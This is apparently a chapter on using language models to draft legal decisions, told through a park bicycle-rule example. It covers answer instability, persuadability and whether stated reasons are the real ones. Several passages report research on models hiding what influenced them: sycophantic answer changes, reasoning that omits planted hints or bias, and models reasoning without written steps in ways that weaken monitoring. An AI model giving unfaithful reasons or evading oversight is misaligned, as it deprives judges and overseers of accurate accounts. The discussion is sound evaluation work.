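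*Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (2026) describes a method in which DeepSeek generates "helpful" premises that connect a premise to a claim and "unhelpful" ones that break the connection. This is useful for laying out an argument that a person has already understood. It would be circular as a test of the argument, because DeepSeek is given in advance the relation its premises have to produce. In Tom's case, a solver would accept either side's argument, depending on whose premise about "vehicle" somebody had added.

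Translating an answer into logic can also decide a case by accident. Feng and Hunter treat two statements as the same if their similarity score exceeds a threshold (0.6 in their example). "A tiger is walking" and "a tiger is moving" score 0.85, and merging them is harmless there. But if "a bicycle enters the park" and "a vehicle enters the park" also scored above the threshold, the program would merge them, and the guardian would win without having to defend his premise that a bicycle is a vehicle.

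A formally accepted argument can therefore still be a bad one. Acceptance means that the claim holds up given the premises, attacks and strengths identified earlier, so any mistake in identifying them carries over into the result. If each of the five steps before the computation were right 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would be right only 59% of the time.

The best reply is that people who read the prose make the same choices without writing them down. A judge who finds ChatGPT's "safe" reading convincing has probably supplied a premise about unclear prohibitions, which Tom's parents can deny only if it is written down. ArgEval's mistake about surgery shows the advantage, since the researchers could see that the objections were right and that the error was in the facts. Inspection works less well for omissions, such as a missing accident book.

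It is also unclear how many of the people affected could use such a graph. *Legal Reasoning Through Factor-Based Reasoning and Argumentation in the Context of Explainability* (Billi, 2025) combines symbolic legal models with machine learning to protect people's right to appeal against AI decisions. Billi acknowledges that he could not test his explanations on a varied group of lawyers and citizens. Dejl and colleagues made their corrections themselves and left user studies for later work.

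Checking a translation takes time, so it makes most sense when many cases share the same arguments, as with a town's park fines. For a single draft judgment, it may be enough to reconstruct the disputed step. The reader who does this should mark any premise they add as their own, then ask for a new draft that either states and defends the premise or does without it. For example, if the draft depends on the premise that every bicycle is a vehicle under the rule, the judge should see that premise stated before she signs.

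## Stability under repetition, rewording and advocacy

A judge can check every premise in a language model's draft, find it sound and sign it, without knowing that the model would have produced an equally good argument for the other side if her clerk had run the prompt again. She cannot tell this from the draft. Courts have to treat like cases alike, so the answer must stay the same unless something relevant changes. If Tom and Anna ride the same kind of bicycle on the same quiet morning, randomness in the model's choice of words is no reason to fine only one of them.

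A tester can look for such differences by changing one thing at a time:

- *Repetition:* ask exactly the same question again.
- *Wording:* ask whether bicycles "fall under" the rule instead of whether the rule "covers" them.
- *Order:* put the guardian's argument after Tom's instead of before it.
- *Advocacy:* give Tom a better argument, such as the point that all the accidents happened before the town separated the paths.

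A judge has no reason to change her answer when a question is repeated, reworded or reordered, but a better argument does give her a reason. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) connects this openness to argument with the old principle that a court must hear the other side, since a hearing is pointless if no argument could change the result. But a judge who always sides with the more skilful lawyer isn't using her own judgment.

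### The same question twenty times

In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) made 500 questions from US federal appeals in which one judge had dissented. They used OpenAI's o1 to condense each case to three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, and to change the names so the case would be harder to recognise. They then asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 which side should win, putting each question to each model 20 times. The researchers set the temperature, which controls the randomness of word choice, to zero.

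Even so, Claude 3.5 gave both answers to 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o to 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 to 50.4%. The companies don't publish enough to show why. One possible cause is that computers round numbers slightly differently when they add them in a different order, and this can change the model's choice between two almost equally likely words.

A question counted as unstable if even one of its 20 answers differed from the rest. A system that favours one side 95% of the time on every question would be unstable on about 64% of them, so "unstable" covers everything from an occasional different answer to an even split.

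The systems mostly wavered on different questions, not on a shared set of close ones. All three wavered on 24 questions, more than the 11 or 12 expected by chance, but the correlations between their stability scores were below 0.2. A judge therefore can't tell from one system's stability whether the law on a question is settled. Claude 3.5 was the most stable system but not the most accurate, matching the real court in 52.9% of its answers, against 53.9% for GPT-4o.

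A legal expert compared opposite answers from the same system and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed only in the weight given to the arguments or interests. In a free-speech case, for example, the result depended on whether a restriction went further than necessary, and the systems sometimes answered that it did and sometimes that it didn't. Either answer might pass a check of its justification. The fault appears only when someone compares the two, because nothing explains why the weights changed.

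Purushothama and colleagues point out that picking the winner of an appeal requires considering every issue in the case, so these rates may not apply to a single question of interpretation. The systems tested are also old. Suttle and Lillis tested newer ones on 15 split decisions, without giving them any arguments. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave their usual answer to a case between 89% and 97% of the time, depending on the system and its reasoning setting. Some small systems did so only about 70% of the time.

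### Small changes in the question

Sobel and colleagues re-ran experiments by people who favour using language models for interpretation. One experiment, from Arbel and Hoffman's 2024 article on generative interpretation, concerned a prenuptial agreement that treated the marriage as lasting until either spouse filed for divorce. The wife had filed, withdrawn the filing and filed again years later, and millions of dollars depended on which filing counted. Arbel and Hoffman had looked at the probabilities a language model gave to "first" and "second" as the next word in its answer.

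Another experiment repeated Judge Newsom's questions about landscaping and the trampoline. The last experiment was about whether "flood" in an insurance policy includes man-made floods. Arbel and Hoffman had measured how close the policy's wording was to various natural and man-made causes by comparing the lists of numbers that language models use to represent text.

| Question | What changed | Result before | Result after |
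|---|---|---|---|
| Which filing counts? | a later version of the same OpenAI model | "second" favoured by over 100 to 1 | "first" favoured by over 2 to 1 |
| Which filing counts? | "the … filing" became "the date of the … filing" | "first" twice as likely | "second" five times as likely |
| Is a trampoline landscaping? | "What is the ordinary meaning of 'landscaping'?" became "whats landscaping mean?" | "yes" twice as often as "no" | "no" six times as often as "yes" |
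| Does "flood" include man-made floods? | the reference point and the scaling of the measurements | natural and man-made causes mixed together | natural and man-made causes largely separate |

In the flood experiment, changing only the scaling produced no clear result, and changing only the reference point made the method fail its own quality check.

The trampoline case shows how chance wording early in an answer can affect its conclusion. Newsom asked for a definition first and then a ruling, so the wording of the definition was part of the input for the ruling. GPT-3.5's definitions all meant much the same. But if a definition ended its list of examples with "other features", a yes was three times as likely as a no, and if it contained the phrase "ordinary meaning", the system tended to say no.

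Forcing a short answer did not make the models more consistent. When Sobel and colleagues made the divorce question multiple choice, most versions of GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 preferred option A, whichever filing it stood for. GPT-4 depended less on the order of the options, but swapping the spouses' names changed how often it avoided committing to an answer, from about 80% of the time to about 50%.

Some rewordings can justify a different answer. "Ordinary meaning" is a lawyer's phrase, and someone who uses it may want a different kind of answer from someone who types "whats landscaping mean?". Changing the spouses' names gives a model no such reason to answer differently.

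All these systems are old, and results for recent ones are better. In the choice-of-law experiment described earlier, from Posner and Saran's *Silicon Formalism* (2026), GPT-5 reached the expected answer in all 200 runs. It did so again when the researchers told it that it was part of an experiment and instructed it to consider sympathy for the parties. That question had an expected answer, though, and a system that is consistent on such questions can still vary in its answers to hard cases.

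Measuring the effect of wording also requires separating it from ordinary variation between runs. *JudgeSense* (2026), a study of 25 language models as graders outside law, compares agreement across rewordings with agreement across exact repeats. Suppose one system gives the same answer 95% of the time on repeats and 80% on rewordings, so rewording lowers agreement by 15 points. For a second system, the figures are 60% and 58%. The second system looks less sensitive to wording only because its answers already vary so much on repeats. On one rating task, more than half of the wording effect disappeared when the researchers reduced a five-point scale to two categories. A yes-or-no question may therefore be safer than a request for a score.

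### When one side has a better advocate

Suttle and Lillis took five of their split decisions from the US Courts of Appeals, five from the Court of Appeal for England and Wales and five from the Irish Supreme Court. The language models GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates. The researchers asked for arguments of up to 300 words for each side of every case and collected 1,200 in all. The prompts for half of the arguments contained only the facts and the legal question, while the rest also included a summary of the arguments in the real case.

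Twenty language model configurations served as judges, and many were the same system with different amounts of reasoning. In each trial, a judge received the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, written by different advocates, and named a winner. The researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, so over many trials each advocate should have the better case about as often as any other. If the advocate's quality made no difference, each would win about half the time.

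Persuadability measures how far the result departs from that 50%. If two advocates win *m*₁ and *m*₂ of their *n* trials against each other, the judge's score is |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*. For example, if one wins 75 of 100 trials and the other 25, the score is 50/200 = 0.25, which equals 75% minus 50%. The maximum score is 0.5. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the judges scored between 0.08 and 0.20, so the stronger advocate typically won 58% to about 70% of the time. When the strongest advocate met the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90% of trials, depending on the judge.

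The formula also counts gaps that arise by chance. With about 100 trials per pair, a judge that tossed a coin would average about 0.04, so this average is a fairer baseline than zero. All the judges' results were still statistically significant.

A low score may mean that the judge forms its own view of the case and keeps to it, or that it cannot tell a good argument from a bad one and chooses more or less at random. Suttle and Lillis ran two more tests to distinguish these explanations. In one, they reversed the order of the parties and their arguments in every trial between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. In the other, a judge first decided a case without any arguments and then received only GPT-5.1's argument for the side it had rejected. The table shows six of the judges, with win rates from the trials in which advocates had not seen the real arguments.

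| Judge | Stronger advocate's average win rate | Answer changed with the order | Answer changed after a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, more reasoning (version 3.1 in the last two columns) | 61.0% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 60.8% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 60.3% | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-chat 3.1 | 68.5% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 61.7% | 35% | 75% |
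| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 58.9% | 58% | 82% |

Mistral Small and GPT-5 nano have win rates similar to Claude Sonnet 4.5's, but the other columns show that they are not as independent. GPT-5 nano named a different winner in 58% of the reversed trials, which is more often than chance. Mistral Small favoured whichever party came second. The large systems in the first three rows mostly kept their answers in both tests, so their low scores probably reflect a settled view of the case. DeepSeek-chat seems able to tell arguments apart but is easily swayed by them.

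Across all 20 judges, reversing the order changed between 11% and 58% of results. Suttle and Lillis conclude that order matters beyond ordinary variation between runs, because the systems were more consistent when they answered repeatedly without arguments, but this doesn't follow for some systems. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer 92% of the time, so two of its runs could disagree up to about 15% of the time even with the order unchanged, and the reversal changed only 11% of its results. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the corresponding figures are about 6% and 18%, so order probably does matter there. The study didn't repeat the trials in their original order, which would have shown how much the results vary without the reversal.

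Another version of the one-sided test included the model's earlier answer in the prompt and presented the opposing argument as the user's reply. The share of trials in which the model changed its answer rose from 11% to 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but fell from 17% to 11% for GPT-5.1. Suttle and Lillis link Claude's result to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. A human judge who uses a chatbot as a "dialectical partner", as Waldon and colleagues suggest, should therefore not assume that her objection was good just because the chatbot changed its answer.

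### Legal content or good writing

A judge may properly follow an advocate who raises a point she would have missed, but not one who merely writes better. To see which mattered more, Suttle and Lillis had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 each argue against a copy of itself that had seen the arguments from the real case. The better-informed copy won more often before all four judges, with win rates from 51% to 68%. Only one of the eight results was significant by itself, and they are not fully independent because the same two advocates appeared before every judge. Still, legal content seems to have some effect.

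In 34 of 40 comparisons, the judges were also less persuadable in the Irish cases than in the American ones. Language models have probably seen much more American law, so they may be better at recognising a strong argument about it. But the advocates also know more American law, which could widen the gap between good and bad advocates. There were also only five cases per country.

Other influences are harder to defend. All four configurations of Qwen3 favoured the side that made more separate arguments, while Gemini 3 Pro favoured the side that made fewer. Submissions that relied mainly on the text of the law did better than those that relied mainly on its purpose. This may not be a bias, because advocates may turn to purpose when the text is against them, as Tom's side does.

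Two law graduates then compared 180 pairs of arguments, each pair for the same side of the same case, and said which was more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on only 100 pairs, which is little better than chance. Both graduates rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the language models did. The language models also consistently rated GPT-4o lowest, but neither graduate did. The language models may be responding to something lawyers don't value. But each advocate appeared in only 90 pairs, so its rating has a margin of error of about ten points, and GPT-4o may be weaker than the graduates' choices suggest.

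### Human judges vary too

It can be fair to expect steadiness from a language model even though judges disagreed about every one of these split decisions, because some variation is unacceptable in people too. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme mention James Shull, a Virginia judge who lost his office for deciding a child custody case by tossing a coin. Two judges disagreeing is also different from one judge contradicting herself, and most of the available comparisons mix the two.

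In Posner and Saran's experiment, GPT-5 gave the expected answer every time, 61 federal judges gave it 52% of the time, and six older language models ranged from 50% to 92%. The judges' departures from the expected answer were partly systematic. Kansas law capped part of the injured plaintiff's damages at $250,000, while Nebraska law had no cap. The judges applied Kansas law in 31% of cases, although it was the expected answer in 46%. They may have thought the cap unjust and used their discretion under the flexible standard to avoid it. Posner and Saran accept that repeated runs of a model are like repeated answers from one person, so the experiment can't show how often a single judge would contradict herself.

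*From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports a test in which a language model extracted the legal issues and citations from 50 judgments twice. Agreement between the two runs was between 73% and 84% for issues and about 74% for citations, lower than the 88% and 97% agreement between two human annotators.

By contrast, different language models with different prompts kept giving the same answer about contracts in *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026). The study hid a negotiated term in real contracts and asked readers to predict it from the rest of the text. Ordinary readers were right about half the time, practising lawyers 59% and language models 88%. The study could compare the predictions with the term the parties had written, which is a good reply to the complaint that nobody can check them. But the models were nearly perfect on commercially normal terms and right only about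 60% of the time on unusual ones, so part of their agreement comes from a shared expectation of what contracts usually contain.

Suttle and Lillis leave a comparison with senior lawyers and judges to future work. The claim that language models vary no more than judges remains a guess until someone gives the same hard cases to both, more than once.

### What averaging can repair

The simplest remedy for variation between runs is to use the majority answer from many runs. Suppose a system favours admitting small bicycles in 70% of runs. Two families who each get a single run will receive the same answer 58% of the time. If the town uses the majority answer from 21 runs for each family, the families will receive the same answer about 95% of the time.

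If the runs split almost evenly, however, chance determines which side wins, and a judge would learn more from the split than from the majority. A vote also provides no reasons for an interpretation. Fifteen runs in Tom's favour may contain several incompatible arguments, and somebody still has to choose one and defend it.

Averaging also cannot remove a mistake that every run shares. In the choice-of-law experiment, GPT-4.1 always applied the law of the state where both parties lived. That was always the expected answer under the flexible standard, but it was always wrong under the firm rule, where more runs would only have made the mistake look more certain.

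Combining different systems helps only if they make different mistakes. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners and 26 language models marked 15 answers to Thai bar exam questions. Where the regulations didn't settle how to mark a point, the examiners split between two coherent readings, but 22 of the 26 models gave marks at or near the majority's. A vote among the models would have hidden that a trained examiner read the point differently.

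A tester can also average over several wordings, but Sobel and colleagues warn that the chosen wordings may all push the system towards the same irrelevant detail. Running each case with the parties in both orders cancels a simple preference for whichever party comes first. If the two orders give different winners, the average is a tie, and the draft should not present the case as clear.

Averaging repeated runs can't correct for unequal advocacy, because the better argument is in the prompt every time. If Tom's parents write their own objection and the town's lawyer uses the strongest system on the market, the town will have that advantage in all 21 runs. The town could reduce this advantage by having one system draft the best case for each side and letting the parents correct theirs before anyone decides.

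## Whether the stated reasons must be the real ones

Suppose the town has run Tom's case through the system 21 times, with a strong argument for each side, and sends his parents a notice. The notice states that Tom must stay out because small children on bicycles have knocked walkers over. The accident book confirms these accidents. But the file also contained the family's postcode, and the system might have let in a child from the other side of town on the same facts. If so, the notice gives a good reason that did not produce the answer.

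*SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) distinguishes a plausible explanation, which looks reasonable to a reader, from a faithful one, which reflects how the system reached its answer. An unfaithful explanation of a legal decision can look principled even when the decision followed a biased or arbitrary pattern. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether it matters if a judge's stated reasons differ from the real ones.

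### The argument that faithfulness does not matter

Prakken sets out an argument that the gap is no serious problem in law:

1. Lawyers assess a decision by its stated justification, not by how the court reached it.
2. The parties, the appeal courts and the public can examine only the stated reasons.
3. So an output with good stated reasons is justified, whatever produced it.

The argument relies on a distinction from the philosophy of science between discovery (how someone arrives at an idea) and justification (how they support it). The philosopher Richard Wasserstrom applied it to courts in his 1961 book *The Judicial Decision*, partly in reply to the American legal realists. One of them, the federal judge Joseph Hutcheson, had written in 1929 that he brooded over a difficult case until he had a hunch about the just result. Another, Jerome Frank, argued that judges generally work backwards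 from a conclusion to the reasons for it. Readers could infer from these accounts that legal rules decide very little.

Wasserstrom replied that the inference confuses the two processes. He imagined a scientist who finds a vaccine by drawing chemical formulas out of a hat. The method is absurd, but trials can still show that the vaccine works. Similarly, a judge can start from a hunch and still reach a decision that the law supports.

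The comparison works less well for a hard case. Trials would rule out nearly every formula in the hat, so it hardly matters how the scientist picked one. Tom's case has no comparable test, and lawyers can defend either result with respectable arguments, so drawing one from a hat would decide who wins.

### When courts look behind the reasons

The first premise is accurate for most appeals, but not all. A higher court will set aside the judgment of a judge who took a bribe, however well he argued it. In 2019 the US Supreme Court reviewed a government plan to ask about citizenship in the national census. Officials had said they needed the answers to enforce voting rights law. The Court accepted that the government could lawfully ask the question, but sent the decision back because the evidence showed that the officials had contrived this explanation.

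Courts rarely go this far, and they usually want strong evidence before they do. These cases also involved people who concealed their motives. A language model that responds to postcodes may have no motive, but the families it turns away are harmed just as much.

Prakken's own reply is that bias should not influence the choice between legally acceptable decisions, even if the court can defend the one it chooses. Suppose the town receives 100 borderline requests from each side of the railway line, and the law allows either answer to each. The requests are otherwise alike, but the system admits 70 families from the north and 40 from the south, and gives a sound reason each time. An appeal court that reads only one notice will find nothing wrong with it.

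Prakken extends the objection to the choice of arguments and evidence, and thinks it applies even more to documents that put one party's case, such as complaints and briefs. Nobody expects a brief to record why the lawyer who wrote it was persuaded, so the danger is presumably in what the document leaves out. If a drafting tool offered weaker arguments to some kinds of client, those clients would never see the stronger ones.

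### What people can examine

The second premise is largely true of human judges, because nobody can make a judge forget Tom's case and decide it again with a different postcode. With a language model, a tester can change the postcode and rerun the case as often as they like, so anyone with access to the same system can examine more than its stated reasons. Tom's parents probably cannot, because they have only the notice.

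Reading the model's intermediate reasoning is a less reliable way to check. Henselmans and colleagues found that reasoning and justification used different argument schemes in at least 20% of dilemmas, but they received GPT-5.4's reasoning only in encrypted form. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, they received summaries, which may misrepresent the reasoning.

People also use stated reasons to predict later decisions. If Tom is told he has to stay out because of accidents on a shared path, Anna's parents can expect a different answer once the town separates cyclists from walkers. They will be wrong if the postcode actually decided Tom's case.

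A human court's published reason can become reliable even if it was a rationalisation, because later judges follow what the first court wrote and the first judge will find it awkward to ignore her own opinion. A language model can follow an earlier notice only if someone gives it to the model, and even then the stated reason would not explain why Tom lost.

### Judges who write up a hunch

Posner and Saran report that none of the groups in the war-crimes experiment mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. Sympathy had not influenced GPT-4o's decisions, but it had swayed the federal judges. The judges may have left it out because they knew it was not a proper legal reason, or they may not have noticed its influence. Their explanations were also short, averaging 93 words.

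So the same omission was consistent with faithful reasons from GPT-4o but left a gap in the reasons of the judges as a group. The experimenters could discover this only by varying the defendant while keeping the law the same, because the explanations alone would not have revealed it.

Legal scholars disagree about how much of their reasoning judges should disclose. David Shapiro argued in a 1987 article, *In Defense of Judicial Candor*, that statutes and precedents cannot restrain judges who feel free to believe one thing about them and write another. Critics of strict candour, such as Scott Idleman, answer that openness can damage a court's authority. Full candour is also harder on courts with several judges, because an opinion that a majority will sign may not contain any one judge's full reasons.

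Micah Schwartzman's work on judicial sincerity suggests a more modest requirement, that a judge should not offer reasons she does not believe, though she need not report everything she thought. A judge who starts from a hunch, as Hutcheson described, could meet this requirement. Judges sometimes complain that an opinion "won't write", meaning they cannot find honest legal support for the result they had in mind. If a judge then changes her vote, the legal reasons have affected her decision even though they came after the hunch.

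A sincerity requirement is hard to apply to a language model because it is doubtful that a model believes anything. But a tester can find out whether the stated reasons affect the model's answer by removing the support for that answer and checking whether the model still gives it.

### What experiments have found

Prakken describes a 2023 experiment in which Miles Turpin and colleagues showed GPT-3.5 example questions whose correct answer was always option A. On new questions, the model tended to choose A even when B was correct, and it argued for A without mentioning the pattern. More worrying examples involved racial and gender bias.

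Later systems wrote much longer reasoning before they answered, but it often left out what had influenced the answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave such systems multiple-choice questions with a hint, for example that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. The equivalent in Tom's case would be a system whose answer changed because of a note in the file that the mayor dislikes bicycles, but whose written reasoning discussed only the ordinary meaning of "vehicle".

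Both experiments used systems that are now old, but the problem remains in newer ones. The UK AI Security Institute tests leading language models before their release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a paper by its researchers, concludes that many of the properties that allow people to oversee these systems are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. One such property is that models need to write their reasoning down. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work, without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong contest student about 40 minutes. Models tested earlier were limited to problems that would take about six minutes.

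*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes tasks that a language model cannot complete without writing down its reasoning from tasks where it could but tends to write it down anyway. In the first case, the text is part of how the model reaches the answer. A system that can do 40 minutes' worth of mathematics without writing out its reasoning can probably also settle a question about a park rule before it writes the first reason. Its reasons could still be faithful, since it could weigh the accident book before writing and then report this accurately, but a reader could no longer assume that the written steps were necessary for the answer.

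None of these results gives a general rate of unfaithfulness. Researchers cannot directly observe how a model reaches its decision, so they rely on indirect measures. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), these measures rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary by task and model. The hint experiments, for instance, detect only influences that the researchers planted, so a model could mention every hint and still leave out a preference that nobody thought to test for.

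### Naming a law and relying on it

The most direct evidence about law comes from *Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026), which tested seven language models with public weights, all much smaller than the leading commercial systems. One task kept the facts of a European Court of Human Rights case fixed and changed the law in the question. The model first had to decide whether the facts violated Article 8, which protects private and family life, and then whether they violated Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment. The instructions required it to name the law it relied on.

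Sadhu and colleagues illustrate the idea with the example of prison staff reading a detainee's medical letters without consent. Those facts clearly concern private life but do not obviously amount to torture, so the answer should depend on which article is being applied.

Six of the models were tested this way on 30 cases each. They named the article in the question in 80% to 100% of their answers, but changing the article changed their verdicts in only 31% to 59% of cases. Sadhu and colleagues conclude that naming an authority is poor evidence that the verdict depends on it.

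The conclusion is probably right, but the second range is hard to interpret by itself, because the same facts may violate both articles or neither. For example, in their test on confidentiality agreements, the researchers asked whether an agreement contained one obligation and then whether it contained another. The correct answers differed in 12 of the 30 cases, so a perfect system would have changed its answer 40% of the time. The six models changed theirs 43% to 50% of the time, which looks almost ideal.

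However, the models changed their answers in only 50% to 67% of the 12 cases where they should have. They must therefore also have changed their answers in roughly a quarter to a half of the remaining cases, where the correct answer stayed the same, but the overall rate doesn't show either mistake.

Some of the changes are probably just instability. When Sadhu and colleagues reworded the question about Article 8 without changing its meaning, five models gave a different verdict in 14% to 23% of cases. Other mistakes may reflect ignorance of the law. One model was right in only 48% of the European cases it answered, about what guessing would achieve. If such a model classifies reading someone's letters as torture, Article 3 may be its real reason, even though it has applied the article wrongly.

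The models' answers changed less in another task, which asked them to choose the correct legal ruling from five candidates. When the researchers replaced the name of the precedent in the text with "Doe v. Roe", at most 22% of the choices changed. This is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness, because the rest of the text stayed the same and may have contained enough information to identify the ruling. A lawyer might not change her answer either, since a precedent's content usually matters more than its name.

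A larger model was no more consistent than the smaller ones. Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), changed its verdict in 40% of the European cases, well within the range of the smaller models. It changed its answer on 77% of the questions about the subject of US Supreme Court opinions, the highest rate in the study.

Sadhu and colleagues also estimated each model's verdict from its internal states at the end of every sentence. The estimates never settled on a verdict before the answer first named the law. But the answers usually named the law in their first sentence, so the method could rarely have detected a verdict earlier. The internal signals behind these estimates, like the factors Zhang and Ashley found in internal activations, may also have no effect on the answer.

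The samples were small, and changing the article also changes the question, as the researchers acknowledge. None of their tasks required a model to choose between readings of a disputed word and defend the choice. To test whether the stated reasons for such a choice are the real ones, a tester would have to change the facts that those reasons depend on.

### Changing the facts in the park

The notice to Tom's parents relies on accidents involving small children. It implies that the answer should become more favourable to Tom if there were no such accidents, and that his postcode should make no difference. A tester can check both implications:

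1. Run the original case many times and count how often Tom has to stay out.
2. Replace the accident book with one that records no accidents over the same period, leave everything else unchanged and run the case again.
3. Restore the accidents, change only the postcode and run it once more.

The table gives invented results for two systems that both sent the parents the same notice.

| Version of the case | What the notice implies | System A keeps Tom out | System B keeps Tom out |
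|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | 45 of 50 runs | 45 of 50 runs |
| No accidents | Tom gets in more often | 12 of 50 runs | 43 of 50 runs |
| Different postcode | no change | 44 of 50 runs | 22 of 50 runs |

System A responds to the accidents but not to the postcode, as its notice implies. System B does the reverse. Its fall from 45 to 43 without the accidents could be chance, but its fall to 22 with a different postcode is too large for that.

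The test needs adjusting when an output gives several reasons. If the notice had also relied on the ordinary meaning of "vehicle", Tom might properly stay out even without the accidents. The tester should then remove each reason separately, and afterwards all of them together. To remove the reason based on ordinary meaning, the tester could add a by-law that defines a vehicle as anything with a motor.

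A system may also find a new reason whenever it loses an old one. If there were no accidents, it might point to ordinary meaning, and if given the new definition, it might appeal to peace and quiet. Either reply could be legitimate, since lawyers may offer a second argument. But if the system keeps Tom out just as often no matter how many reasons the tester removes, it is probably defending a fixed answer.

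Another version of the test borrows the idea of sufficiency from research on systems that mark the important words in a document. Researchers check whether the marked words alone lead to the same prediction. In the park example, the tester would give the system the rule and only the facts the notice mentions. If the system now lets Tom in, something else in the file was keeping him out. That may be a legitimate reason the notice should have included, such as a steep slope by the pond.

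Someone has to decide which facts are legally irrelevant before running the test. A postcode, for example, would matter if the park admitted only local residents. The change must also avoid implying other facts. If the tester deletes the accident book, the system may infer that the town lost its records, so it is better to include a record stating that there were no accidents. There is also no complete list of irrelevant facts. A tester might vary names, postcodes and spelling mistakes in the parents' letter and miss that the system favours families who write longer letters.

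A system can pass the test and still give a bad reason. If it excludes everything with wheels and cites the wheels when it turns away a pushchair, its stated reason is faithful. The test also cannot prove what produced a single notice, because it measures how the system tends to respond over many runs. It is therefore most useful to a town that decides hundreds of requests, where a hidden tendency can affect many families.

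In a single draft, an unfaithful reason may still be a good argument, and a judge can assess it without knowing where it came from. But she cannot tell from the draft why it favours one defensible result over another. She could have her clerk run the case several more times with the accident record changed to a clean one. If the new drafts keep Tom out just as confidently on another ground, she should ask for the best draft in his favour before she decides.

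## Reasons owed to the public, and who must stand behind them

Suppose a draft that keeps Tom out has passed every check so far. Its argument survives the objections, the precedents it cites exist, and its answer changes when the accident record changes. His parents could still complain that nobody at the court thought about their case. Whether the complaint is fair depends on what a court owes the people it binds.

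### Three demands on a decision

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls held that officials who use state power on fundamental questions should justify it with reasons that citizens of any religion or philosophy could reasonably accept. He called this public reason and described a supreme court as its exemplar. Under this standard, a judge may not base a ruling on her faith or private morality. Rawls was writing about constitutional questions, but the restriction also suits small cases, such as a dispute over a bicycle by-law, because a by-law also binds people who share few of the judge's beliefs.

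In a 2011 essay on the rule of law and procedure, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron writes that a fair hearing includes the right to present arguments and to hear reasons that respond to them. He says that applying a rule to a person differs from dealing with a rabid animal or a dilapidated house, because the person has a point of view that the court must consider.

Together, these ideas place three demands on a decision about Tom:

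- *Legal reasons.* His parents can understand the grounds and recognise them as law, even if they think the decision is wrong.
- *An answer.* The reasons deal with what the parents argued, for instance that all the accidents happened before the town separated the paths.
- *Someone to hold to the reasons.* A person or public body has to defend them on appeal, apply them to the next child and take the blame if they are bad.

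A language model's output can meet the first demand. The second causes most of the disagreement. The output can contain a reply to the parents if their letter is in the prompt, but that may or may not be enough if nobody considered what they wrote. No wording can meet the third demand, which concerns people and institutions.

### Judging the text alone

Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, defends the view that the page is enough. He wrote before language models could draft a passable judgment, and his argument is conditional on their learning to do so:

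1. What matters about anyone who does a job is whether the output provides what people need, not how they produced it.
2. What people need from a judicial opinion is that it persuades competent readers that the result is legally right.
3. A blind contest can measure this.
4. So courts should accept a program as a judge if it persuades at least as well as the average human judge.

In the contest, a program and perhaps ten ordinary judges would write opinions on the same cases. A panel of retired judges would say which opinions persuaded them, without knowing who wrote each one. The winning program could then decide real cases by writing the best opinion it can for each possible result and issuing the most persuasive one. Volokh requires an opinion because he thinks a bare result would not be credible, but he doesn't require the opinion to explain how the program actually chose.

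Volokh adopts the second premise because lawyers disagree about what is correct or fair, and one lawyer may find several answers defensible. He therefore asks each reader only whether the opinion persuaded them.

In 2024 the appellate lawyer Adam Unikowsky tried something similar with real cases. He gave Claude the briefs from 37 US Supreme Court cases, and it decided 27 as the Court had. In the other ten, he often found Claude's analysis more persuasive than the Court's. According to Above the Law, Justice Elena Kagan said Claude had done "an exceptional job" on a question about the right to confront witnesses that had twice divided the Court. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) describes a later experiment in which Unikowsky put the justices' questions from one of his own cases to Claude Opus 4. Many answers sounded plausible, though some missed the point of the question.

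Sobel and colleagues object that Unikowsky changes his standard. Claude scored 73% when measured by agreement with the Supreme Court. But if Claude was right in the cases where it disagreed with the Court, the Court's decisions can't be the standard, and readers have to trust Unikowsky's judgment instead.

Volokh's panel is better than a single enthusiast, but it has a similar weakness. An opinion that leaves out the accident book might well persuade ten retired judges who don't know the book exists. To notice the gap, they would need the whole file and both sides' arguments, and they would then be more or less deciding the case themselves. In a hard case, the panel might also find the best opinion for each side persuasive. The program would then pick the winner by a small difference in persuasiveness, which could come from the writing rather than the law.

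### What a good opinion used to show

Sobel and colleagues reject Volokh's first premise, at least for courts. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People accept a judge's ruling as legitimate because she worked in good faith from the legal sources to the result.
2. They can't watch her do this, so they infer it from her opinion, which used to be hard to write in any other way.
3. A language model can produce an equally polished opinion for whichever side the user names.
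4. So a polished opinion no longer shows that anyone did the work.

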